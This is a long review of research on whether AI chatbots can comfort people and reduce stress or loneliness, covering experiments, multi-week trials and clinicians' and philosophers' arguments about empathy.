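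People who thought the reply came from AI were less anxious (*d* = 0.57) and less stressed (*d* = 0.37) than those who thought it came from a coworker, and they worried less about what the supporter thought of them. A second study, with 1,099 people, added a supposed hotline worker to check whether the difference arose because people would have to face the coworker again. People who thought the reply came from AI were again less anxious, though the difference was smaller (*d* = 0.30), and replies attributed to the hotline worker did no better than those attributed to the coworker.

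Differences in the situations people faced may explain why the AI label helped here and hurt in Rubin and colleagues' studies. Someone whose boss has scolded them may not want another person assessing their behavior, whereas someone describing a loss may mostly want sympathy. Participants here may also have pictured a much simpler machine, since Raveendhran and Foulk ran these two studies in 2021, before ChatGPT. An experimenter could test the first explanation by asking people to describe either something embarrassing or something sad, and randomly labeling the same reply as human or AI.

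The benefit was less clear in real exchanges. In a third study, 448 people described an unpleasant encounter of their own and got one reply, either from GPT-3.5 Turbo or from another participant. Those who wrote to the AI feared judgment less, but they were no less anxious, stressed or upset. Raveendhran and Foulk had not predicted an overall difference, because the quality of the replies varied. They still conclude that lower fear of judgment improved well-being in this study, since people who feared judgment less also felt better. But being upset could also make people fear judgment more. And if the fear did make people feel worse, the human replies must have had some other advantage that offset this.

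In later studies, participants chatted with an AI that half of them believed was a human hotline worker. Those who knew it was an AI said its empathy exceeded their expectations by a wider margin than those who thought it was human. This is consistent with Rubin and colleagues, because a reply can exceed expectations by more and still seem less empathic. For example, a reader might expect an empathy level of 3 out of 10 from an AI and 8 from a human, then rate the same reply 6 if they think the AI wrote it and 8 if they think the human did.

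In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and about two-thirds chose the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation and told them which it was. The analysis covered 944 people.

Participants who had chosen AI and got it rated its empathy clearly higher than people rated the human strangers' empathy, while those who had wanted a human but got AI rated its empathy about the same as the strangers'. Another AI model coded the AI's replies as equally empathic in both cases, so the difference probably arose in how people received them.

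Shi and colleagues emphasize whether people got what they chose. If that were important in itself, it should also have mattered to people who talked to a human, but it made no significant difference to them. A simpler explanation is that some people like support from AI, so they choose it and then enjoy it. Choosing a stranger over AI is also different from choosing a friend. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people still tend to prefer human empathy, even when they have to wait for it.

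### Heart rate variability and feeling connected

In *Physiologically Stressful, Socially Connecting* (2026), Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues randomly assigned 297 people to a conversation with a human, a conversation with a chatbot, or a control group. Talking to the human reduced loneliness and increased feelings of connection more than talking to the chatbot did. The study measured loneliness around a single conversation, not over weeks.

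Heart rate variability fell in both the human and the chatbot conversations. Proctor and colleagues interpret this as bodily strain, and propose that human conversation takes some "social activation energy" but gives people a stronger sense of connection in return. The chatbot conversations also strained the body but brought less connection, so effort alone can't explain why people feel close.

Mental effort and changes in breathing can lower heart rate variability, so a fall needn't mean distress either. Feng, Roslan and colleagues (2021), in *Conversational Task Increases Heart Rate Variability*, reported a rise during conversation in people prone to feeling socially isolated. Judged by this measure alone, the conversation in Proctor and colleagues' experiment would look like a mild stressor, even though it left people less lonely.

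### Bad news from a supposed AI

The most detailed evidence on stress hormones comes from an experiment about receiving bad news, a harder situation than seeking comfort. In *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations* (2022), Mayer, Swysen and colleagues had 163 healthy volunteers play patients. A physician told them they had a one in three chance of having Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable brain disease, and then, after a short break, that a genetic test was positive. The volunteers knew the test and diagnosis weren't real.

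The researchers randomly assigned participants to a human physician, in person or by video, or to a supposed AI physician, either a text chatbot or a speaking avatar. A member of the research team secretly controlled both the chatbot and the avatar. The experiment therefore shows how people respond when they believe they are dealing with AI, but doesn't test what any AI system can do.

| Physician | Reported stress | How credible the situation seemed | Multiple-choice questions answered correctly |
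|---|---|---|---|
| Human, in person | 63 | 48 | 93% |
| Human, by video | 64 | 45 | 96% |
| "AI" chatbot | 51 | 45 | 86% |
| "AI" avatar | 53 | 32 | 94% |

Average stress was 52 in the two AI groups combined and 64 in the two human groups (*d* = 0.46), the opposite of what Mayer and colleagues had expected. With about 40 people per group, no two individual groups differed significantly.

Stress was almost the same in person as by video, and almost the same with the text chatbot as with the speaking avatar. This suggests that the channel mattered little, and that stress depended more on whether people thought a human was delivering the news. But nobody exchanged text messages with a physician they believed was human, and the avatar looked and sounded different from the physician on video, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the believed sender from that of the channel.

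The cortisol results support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Cortisol fell over time in every group, perhaps because people were most nervous when they arrived, and its overall level did not differ significantly between groups. On a logarithmic scale, the fall was about one and a half times as steep in the combined AI groups as in the human groups, and this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age, sex and caffeine. For the avatar alone, the difference was barely significant and disappeared after adjustment. The overall difference in slope is suggestive but needs replication.

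People may have found the supposed AI less stressful because they feared its judgment less, as in Raveendhran and Foulk's studies. They may also have taken it less seriously. People who found the situation more credible reported more stress, and average credibility was about 8 points lower in the AI groups, though this difference was not significant. Even at the steepest rate in the study, about half a point of stress per point of credibility, the difference in credibility would account for only about 4 of the 11 or 12 points of stress separating the groups.

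Inattention might also explain the chatbot group's low stress. This group answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly than the video and avatar groups, and someone who takes in less of a diagnosis has less to fear. But inattention can't fully explain the difference, because people who talked to the avatar remembered about as much as those who talked to a human, yet their stress was almost as low as the chatbot group's.

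Lower stress isn't clearly a better outcome here. A real patient who is upset because they understand the diagnosis may be more ready to ask about treatment than one who is calm because they don't understand it yet.

### Why a heart slows down

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Outperform Human Agents in Anxiety Symptom Alleviation?*, measured recovery from anxiety more directly. They made participants anxious and then had an AI or an untrained human talk to them and tell jokes. With the AI, heart rate fell by more than 10 beats per minute, and brief bursts of sweating became less frequent. The human helpers' effects varied more.

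Heart rate usually falls after a short scare even without help, as it did in Kambara and colleagues' experiment, so the important comparison is with people who recover alone. Wang and colleagues' abstract mentions no such group and gives no sample size, so readers can't judge how much of the fall the AI caused. The use of jokes also complicates the result, because a joke can distract someone without making them feel supported, and untrained people probably vary more in how well they tell jokes than a single AI system does.

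A small study of a different task had results in the opposite direction. In *Moods, Bots, and Bodies*, 30 university students spent 25 minutes brainstorming with either a teacher or a chatbot. Mood improved in both groups, but the chatbot group reported more stress and discouragement and showed more total cardiovascular activation. With about 15 students per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. Brainstorming is also work, so the chatbot group may have been frustrated with the task rather than missing a person's comfort.

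In everyday life, posture and movement also make heart rate harder to interpret. In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied a stress-management chatbot and recorded the heart rates of 30 users with a wearable ring. Heart rate averaged 76 beats per minute during conversations, about 4 beats lower than in the hour before or the hour after. But people generally sit down to use a chatbot, and they may have been walking around earlier. The averages also came from different sets of conversations, 107 for heart rate during a conversation and 290 for the hours around it. The researchers did not adjust for activity and had no comparison group wearing rings, so they rightly declined to attribute the lower heart rate to the chatbot.

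Heart rate can fall most in the people who were most uncomfortable. *Investigating "Another Me" digital twin technology* describes an experiment in which some participants watched a video meant to ease tension before they talked online with a stranger. Their heart rate was almost the same before and after the conversation, while it fell by about 2 beats per minute in the other group, who had been more anxious beforehand. The researchers suggest that this group was relieved the conversation was over. If so, the larger fall reflected earlier stress rather than a more soothing conversation.

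A researcher who finds that people's hearts slow down while they talk to an AI therefore has several explanations to check.

| Possible reason for a slower heart | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The replies comforted the person | Ask how calm they feel, and compare them with people who wrote but got no reply |
| The stressor had ended | Compare them with people who recovered alone |
| The replies distracted them | Bring up the problem again later and see whether the distress returns |
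| They didn't take the exchange seriously | Ask whether they believed in it, and test what they remember |
| They were sitting still | Record movement, and keep everyone in the same position |

Distraction can be useful, and it may be why Hooker and colleagues' mundane texts were linked to a smaller rise in blood pressure than supportive ones. Someone who needs to sleep before a meeting may want an hour without thinking about it. But distracting someone is different from helping them see the meeting as less threatening, and researchers can't tell the two apart from heart rate recorded during the chat.

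High arousal is ambiguous for the same reason. Someone admitting something shameful for the first time may have a racing heart throughout the conversation and still feel deeply supported.

Researchers could test whether the calming effect of a chat lasts by studying people awake at two in the morning, afraid of being fired at a meeting later that day. Two groups could get the same written replies, with one told that a human wrote them and the other that AI did, while a third group wrote about the problem and got no reply. Researchers could record heart rate and how calm people felt during the exchange and again just before the meeting. If people who thought they were writing to AI were calmer at night than those who got no reply, but just as frightened in the morning, the chat had probably only distracted them.

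## Trials of chatbots lasting days or weeks

Calming someone for an evening is easier than changing how they feel over a month. In trials where people used a chatbot for weeks, symptoms of depression fell in one, while loneliness hardly changed in several and rose in the largest. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the trials compared chatbots with different alternatives and measured feelings at different times.

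### Therabot and the waiting list

Therabot is a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to treat mental health conditions. The psychiatrist Michael Heinz and the clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson began work on it in 2019, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). It uses a large language model that the team trained further on dialogues selected by experts. The Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental health research, reports that the work took more than 100,000 hours and that Therabot's approach is based on newer forms of CBT.

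*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for the next four.

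Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that symptoms of all three conditions improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression.

The 51% includes improvement that would have happened without Therabot, because some people with depression recover without treatment. Researchers can subtract that recovery by using a waiting list as a comparison, which they can't do with surveys of crisis line users. But this comparison still makes a treatment look more effective than it is. Suppose everyone starts with a depression score of 16, and a month later the average is 8 with the chatbot and 13 on the waiting list, a difference of 5 points. If a simple app with daily reminders and written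 exercises would have brought the average down to 10, only 2 of those points are due to the conversation with AI.

People on a waiting list know they aren't getting treatment, so they have no reason to expect to feel better yet. Some may also put off looking for other help because they know their turn is coming. That would leave them worse off than if they had never joined the trial, and make the treatment look better by comparison. The trial of Panoply, the peer support platform, used a stricter comparison, since its control group also wrote about their problems but got no replies.

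The comparison for each condition also included few people. If the three conditions were equally common, about 35 people with each condition used Therabot and 35 waited, which is enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Statistically significant results from groups this small tend to exaggerate the benefit.

Participants said they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional. None of them worked with a human therapist as part of the trial, so this doesn't show that the two are equally good. As with internet-based CBT, improvement may also have come from practicing skills rather than being comforted. Therabot was available at any hour and may have calmed users when they were distressed, but symptom scores taken weeks apart can't show whether it did.

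Language models have advanced a great deal since Heinz and colleagues ran the trial. A newer version of the chatbot might do better or might respond in ways the team never tested.

### Texting a student or a chatbot

The trial most relevant to the difference between channel and partner is about loneliness. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student picked at random. Others texted "Sam", a chatbot instructed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

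Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, students sent it between eight and ten messages a day, about as many as they sent a human partner. The students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, before the trial and on day 15.

| | Texted a student | Texted Sam | Wrote a sentence |
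|---|---|---|---|
| Change in loneliness | About −9% | About −2% | About −2% |
| Empathy in the partner's messages | Less | More | No partner |
| Likelihood of continuing afterward | Highest | Lower | Lowest |

Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than other students did after writing in their journals, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. But this relief did not lead to less loneliness after two weeks.

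A significant fall in loneliness in one group but not in another doesn't by itself show that the groups differ, but the comparison with the journal group helps. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that students who texted a peer ended up less lonely than those who kept a journal, while students who texted Sam were just as lonely as the journal writers.

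The result is evidence that text can connect people. The students became less lonely after exchanging written messages with someone they barely knew, so neither a familiar voice nor years of touch can explain the change. If bodily exchange were necessary, texting a stranger should have reduced loneliness no more than writing in a journal.

The trial is also evidence that the partner matters. Both groups texted and sent similar numbers of messages, so the lack of a voice or a body can't explain why Sam did worse. A lack of kind words can't explain it either, since Sam expressed more empathy than the students did. But Sam's partners knew it was a chatbot, and a student could also talk about their own first weeks at the university, need comforting in return, or suggest a study group. The trial didn't test these differences separately, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

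Petrova notes that the human pairs also met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, so text wasn't their only channel. A few minutes together seems unlikely by itself to make someone less lonely two weeks later, but it could change how the messages felt, because the student could picture their partner's face. Pairs at the same university could also have met during the two weeks. Pairing students at different universities who had never met would avoid both problems.

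The benefit was modest, partly because the average student reported feeling lonely only "rarely" to begin with. On the questionnaire's usual scale of 1 (never) to 4 (often), rarely is a 2, so a 9% fall would be just under 0.2 points, or nearly a fifth of the way to the lowest possible score. People who are severely lonely have more room to improve, but they might find it harder to text a stranger every day.

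With about 99 students per group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Its sensitivity was probably somewhat lower for the peer group, because two students who text each other may have a good or bad fortnight together, so their results aren't fully independent. Li's (2025) thesis on the same trial, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, concludes with suitable caution that texting a peer "may be more effective".

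OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-4o mini, but they might not change the result, because GPT-4o mini already expressed empathy better than the students did. A newer model would have to improve on something else, such as remembering what a student was worried about the previous week.

### Relief that fades by the next day

An earlier set of experiments, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict the student trial. People reported how lonely they felt just before and just after a single session in which they either talked to an AI companion, talked to a person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. The AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and more than watching videos did.

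Participants had expected the AI companion to help less than it did, so their expectations are less likely to explain the improvement they reported. However, they could still have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

In another experiment, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?*, a 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathic chatbot reduced loneliness most. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathic reduced it slightly, and a useless one had no effect, so typing to a machine can't by itself explain the reduction.

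De Freitas and colleagues then had people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The working paper reports that the companion consistently reduced loneliness over the week. The abstract of the published article, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), more precisely describes "momentary reductions" after each use.

| Day | Loneliness before the chat (0 to 100) | Loneliness after the chat |
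|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 42 |
| 4 | 50 | 42 |
| 7 | 50 | 42 |
| 15 | 50 | No chat |

The findings of De Freitas and colleagues and those of Li and colleagues can both be true of the same person. A person could feel 8 points less lonely after every conversation and still be as lonely on day 15 as on day 1. Comparing loneliness before and after each chat would show a consistent benefit, but comparing the first day with the last would show none.

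The age of the models can't explain the conflict. De Freitas and colleagues built their chatbot on GPT-3, according to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a summary of a research seminar. GPT-3 is older and weaker than the model behind Sam, yet the chatbot brought relief. Li and her colleagues also saw relief right after a conversation, and Li told 404 Media that "making people feel momentarily happy is not that hard."

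Relief of 8 points might be enough to let the person lying awake before a meeting with their manager get to sleep. A chatbot may suit someone who is frightened for one night better than someone who has been lonely for a year, since the two need different things.

### A month of personal conversations in France

Loneliness went up in the largest trial. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with a chatbot for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The trial included 12,365 people, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

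Participants chose their own AI tool, such as ChatGPT or Le Chat, so the trial tested the consumer chatbots available in January and February 2026. These were much newer than GPT-4o mini, though the companies have since updated their models.

At the end of the month, people in the chatbot group were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood than people in the comparison group. They also ate more dinners alone. Yet they found their conversations pleasant, and Osmonbekov reports that their average rating was higher than the comparison group's. Enjoying a conversation with a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that a month of them will make someone less lonely.

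The researchers set out competing predictions in their plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). Daily conversations might help people sort out their feelings or encourage them to dwell on their problems. They might give people the confidence to contact friends, or they might replace friends. The worse moods are consistent with rumination, and the extra dinners alone are consistent with chatbots replacing friends, so both harmful explanations remain possible. The two effects could also reinforce each other. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI might prolong rumination and leave someone slightly less inclined to go out or call anyone.

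The researchers never saw the conversations, which protected participants' privacy but meant they could not check whether people who ruminated more became lonelier. The trial also had no group that wrote about personal matters without getting a reply. Pennebaker and Beall's students felt worse just after writing about a trauma, so some of the harm might come from thinking about one's problems every day rather than from the replies.

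Being told to have these conversations could also have affected the results. Someone who would normally turn to a chatbot only after a bad day had to find something personal to discuss on good days too. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, people who had wanted a human but got AI found it less empathic than people who had chosen AI did. The French trial therefore shows what happens when people are encouraged to talk to AI every day, which helps in judging a proposed remedy for loneliness, but it provides less evidence about people who use a chatbot when they feel they need one.

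In such a large trial, a harm can also be statistically significant but very small. In the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers calculated that 8,000 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. With a difference that small, the average person in the chatbot group would be lonelier than about 52% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The paper's abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so the harm could be anything from barely noticeable to serious.

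Dropout could also affect the result. The researchers expected to lose about 20% of participants between the two surveys and planned to analyze the people who answered both. If people with busy social lives got tired of daily chats and left the trial, the remaining chatbot group would be lonelier than the comparison group even if the chats had no effect.

The researchers took several precautions against bias from uneven dropout. They adjusted for how lonely people had been at the start, and in a pilot with 1,000 people they found no sign that dropout differed between the groups. They also planned to calculate "Lee bounds", which show how far uneven dropout could have shifted the result. If more people finish in one group, this method removes the surplus from that group's highest scores, then repeats the calculation with the surplus removed from the lowest scores instead.

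### Word games and synthetic voices

Two other trials lasting several weeks each tested something different, and neither found an overall effect. In Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group chatted with an AI companion every day and the other played word games. Loneliness and relationships with other people did not differ significantly between the groups. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial lasted 21 days and had 183 participants, and that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

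People who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who did reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. This pattern did not appear among people playing word games. It suggests that an average effect of zero may hide quite different responses, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign anyone to see a chatbot as humanlike.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether talking to a chatbot by voice rather than text affects loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to use GPT-4o for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They also varied whether people discussed personal topics, impersonal topics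 or anything they liked.

None of these assignments had a significant effect. The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported small benefits of voice, but the revised version does not. With roughly 327 people per channel, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. A large advantage for voice over text is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible.

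This doesn't contradict the experiment in which girls' cortisol fell after they heard their mothers. Fang and colleagues' participants heard a synthetic voice, not a parent's, and the researchers measured loneliness over a month instead of cortisol over an hour. If a voice comforts people mainly because it belongs to someone they love, giving a chatbot a pleasant voice should add little comfort.

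Every participant used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using it made people more or less lonely than not using it. People who used it more had worse outcomes whichever version they had. Because participants decided for themselves how long to chat, this doesn't establish that heavy use caused harm, although news reports often present it that way. For example, a person whose relationship ended in the second week might both chat more and feel lonelier.

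### Following people for a year

Surveys repeated over months can at least show which change comes first. Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that 2,149 people took part and 979 completed all four surveys.

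When people's use of chatbots for companionship increased, they tended to report more emotional isolation later. Increased isolation also tended to precede more chatbot use. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and of similar size. But the researchers measured emotional isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, while chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

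The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore more consistent than the evidence that chatbots make people lonely. A single question is a noisier measure than a broad, stable questionnaire, though it may also pick up changes that the questionnaire misses. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory. An event between surveys, such as a move to a new city, could also have increased both chatbot use and loneliness, with loneliness taking longer to build up.

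*Living with AI Companions* (2026) likewise links sustained use of AI companions to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. This link can't show that the companions caused people to withdraw, but an experiment that takes AI away can test whether using it reduces contact.

### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. Software blocked more than 30 popular assistants. Because both groups faced some restriction, it was harder for participants to guess what the researchers expected of them.

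Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. The published *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be close to zero. People in this group also reported more social support and more frequent in-person interactions. Their working hours did not change significantly.

About 84% of these people used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, so they weren't giving up a confidant. The likelier explanation is that AI had replaced small, practical contacts with people. In 7.7% of the written answers about how their social lives had changed, people mentioned asking friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked AI for. However, 42.3% of the answers described little or no change.

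Giving up AI made people in the experiment less lonely but did not significantly change their emotional state, whereas Sam improved moods in the student trial without making students less lonely.

Two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group was still less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.16 standard deviations. This result is less secure because 76% of the two-week group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the comparison group. The two-week group also reported using AI less, but among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups' use did not differ significantly. The two-week group may have kept up the habit of asking people for help, or two weeks without AI may have led them to see themselves as more sociable and answer accordingly.

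All participants were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the results may not apply to people who depend on a chatbot for comfort and would refuse the offer.

### What the chatbot is compared with

The studies of loneliness fit together better once their designs are side by side.

| Study | AI | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Chatbot built on GPT-3 | Doing nothing, videos or a person | Lower right after a chat |
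| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, 2 weeks | Texting a student or writing a sentence | Same as writing a sentence |
| Guingrich and Graziano | AI companion, 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4o, 4 weeks | Text or two kinds of voice, all with AI | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | Participants' choice in early 2026, 4 weeks | Life as usual | Higher with daily chats |
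| Zhao and colleagues | No AI assistants for 2 weeks | No AI assistants for 1 day | Lower without AI |

The small trials can't rule out the harm that the French trial found. If daily conversations with a chatbot raise loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, a simple comparison between Sam and the journal, with about 99 students per group, would miss the effect about nine times in ten. Guingrich and Graziano's trial had slightly smaller groups and would miss it at least as often. The French trial was large enough to detect an effect that small, so its result doesn't conflict with those of the small trials.

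What a trial compares the chatbot with matters at least as much as the number of participants. Talking to a chatbot takes time that a person would have spent on something else, and the measured effect depends on what that was. If an evening chat lowers a person's loneliness by 2 points, a video leaves it unchanged, and dinner with a friend lowers it by 5, the chatbot will look helpful compared with the video and harmful compared with the dinner.

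This may be why the clearest benefits come from experiments in which everyone spent 15 minutes in a session and could not have gone to see a friend instead. In the French trial, people could stay home instead of having dinner with someone, and some apparently did. The trial's average result may not apply to chats at two in the morning, which mostly replace lying awake.

People with few chances to see anyone may also lose less by talking to a chatbot. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on the student trial, told UBC that students have many opportunities to socialize and that AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot program in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but some of them might have become less lonely without it. A randomized trial could offer half the participants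 the chatbot and the other half a weekly text exchange with a volunteer.

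## Arguments that only a human can give this support

Some clinicians and philosophers believe no chatbot could match the volunteer in such a trial. Their arguments mix claims about effects with claims about value. A claim about effects predicts what will happen to a person, such as that they will stay frightened or be lonelier in a month. A claim about value concerns what the support is worth, and it can be true even if the person never notices a difference. For example, if a husband has an assistant write his loving texts, they may comfort his wife as much as his own would, but he still wrongs her.

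Clinicians often move between empirical claims and claims about what counts as a therapeutic relationship. Burgess (2025), in *Comment by APS CEO Dr Zena Burgess*, accepts that people feel they have a similar relationship with therapy chatbots, then objects that "ultimately it's not". *Legislation Required to Prohibit Artificial Intelligence (AI) Therapy* (2026), from three Irish bodies representing psychiatrists, counselors and psychologists (the College of Psychiatrists of Ireland, IACP and PSI), calls for a legal ban on AI therapy. It says there is no evidence that AI can achieve the therapeutic alliance, but it defines that alliance as "the real human relationship between therapist and client", which excludes AI whatever the evidence. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which users rated their alliance with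 a therapy bot about as highly as people rate theirs with in-person therapists.

### Co-regulation without a nervous system

For *Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*, Kuang, Pope and Zhang (2026) interviewed 18 US psychotherapists. Participants said that much of therapy's power comes from empathy and co-regulation with another person, and that AI can't offer this because it has no emotions, life experience or nervous system. One said that when she takes a deep breath, her client unconsciously takes one too. She attributed this to mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when a person acts and when they see someone else do the same thing.

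The therapists are right about co-regulation in the strict sense, and no observation could prove them wrong about it. Concluding that AI calms nobody would also require that people calm down only through co-regulation. But partners' prewritten texts improved students' moods without any two-way exchange, and one of the therapists felt real comfort while talking to an AI during a difficult time.

The argument also applies to people who text, since a client reading a message can't see or hear the therapist take a deep breath. Yet therapy by message didn't do much worse than therapy by video, which is evidence that such signals aren't essential. AI might even pick up some bodily signals that a person texting would miss. In *Mentalizing Without a Mind*, Yirmiya and Fonagy (2025) suggest that AI with suitable sensors could detect and mirror nonverbal signals, but that its lack of a body would limit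 any authentic synchrony. For example, a program could slow a breathing exercise as the user's heart slowed, but it would have no arousal of its own for the user to steady.

Some professionals argue more modestly that the calm doesn't last. The British counseling body NCPS concedes in its *Briefing Note AI and Mental Health* that a chatbot can soothe someone temporarily, but says the person may still be unable to regulate their emotions. In its view, therapy teaches people to co-regulate and to soothe themselves, partly by supporting them as they face discomfort and repair misunderstandings. Garrick (2025), who heads a British council of psychotherapists, says AI "can soothe a moment" but can't sustain regulation without attachment.

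Researchers could test this by randomly offering some people a chatbot for six months, then taking it away and comparing how everyone copes with a stressful event. The results would count against the claim if the chatbot group coped better than people who had never had the chatbot, and about as well as people who had spent the six months in therapy.

Part of NCPS's case is about how chatbots are designed rather than their lack of a body. NCPS says they always validate users and never push back. But in Kuang and colleagues' study, one therapist had a client who was told by ChatGPT to apologize to his roommate after an argument. She thought he might have been furious if a therapist had said the same. This is one anecdote, but it shows that a chatbot doesn't have to agree with everything.

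### Whether a text can show what someone feels

Philosophers disagree about whether texting takes the body out of communication. In phenomenology, which studies experience from the first-person point of view, empathy means directly perceiving another person's experience in their expressive behavior. For example, someone can see a friend's happiness in her smile without inferring it or feeling happy themselves.

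The philosopher Thomas Fuchs argued in 2014 that people can't directly perceive each other's feelings online, because they deal with "pictures and symbols" instead of bodies. He says readers imagine the writer's feelings and project them onto the words. In *Taking empathy online* (2024), Osler replies that Fuchs confuses the physical body with the lived body, the body through which a person experiences the world and expresses themselves.

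The lived body can extend beyond the skin. In an example from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a blind man feels the cobbles at the tip of his cane, not in his hand. Osler adds that if someone with a prosthetic arm shakes both fists in annoyance, we see the annoyance in both. Osler argues that words can also become part of the lived body, because people often discover what they feel by saying it. When a friend called Diego writes on WhatsApp about his new partner, Osler sees his excitement in the speed of his messages, the emojis and the wild punctuation.

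Osler claims only that some empathy is possible in texting that resembles conversation, not that such texting matches meeting in person. Delays are a difficulty because phenomenologists usually describe empathy as perceiving what someone feels now. Osler draws on work by the philosopher Joel Krueger about people who, when talking with autistic people, stop finding the longer pauses awkward. People who text may similarly come to treat a reply that arrives minutes later as part of the same moment.

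Osler's best evidence against Fuchs is that messages surprise us. In an argument by text, the other person's anger can come as a shock, which would be odd if the reader had supplied it. But a novel can surprise its reader too, so surprise doesn't show that we perceive a feeling rather than infer it. An experiment could check whether readers correctly identify feelings they didn't expect. Osler's position would look weak if they did no better than chance, but if they did well, Fuchs could still say that they had inferred the feelings correctly. No experiment could settle that part of the dispute, because it depends on what counts as perceiving.

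Osler's defense of texting doesn't extend to chatbots. Diego's messages express excitement he feels. If a chatbot feels nothing, a reader who sees warmth in its message is mistaken, like someone who takes a grimace for a smile, though the reader may still find the message comforting.

### Empathy without feeling

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, argue that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both" in medical care. They define clinical empathy as imagining what a moment, such as hearing a cancer diagnosis, is like for a particular patient, guided by the clinician's own emotional response. They argue that this empathy benefits patients and requires emotions that resonate with the patient's. They conclude that AI can't provide it because AI can recognize emotions but doesn't have any.

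They describe three benefits of a doctor's empathy. Patients tell doctors more when they sense that the doctor is emotionally in tune with them. Patients are more likely to follow treatment when they trust the doctor, and that trust depends heavily on whether the doctor seems genuinely worried when there is reason to be. Cancer patients who felt that their doctor empathized with them coped better with the diagnosis.

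In all three cases, the benefit is associated with what the patient perceives. A patient might benefit a lot from a doctor who looked worried but wasn't, and not at all from one who was deeply worried but hid it. The evidence therefore doesn't show that the doctor's feelings themselves help.

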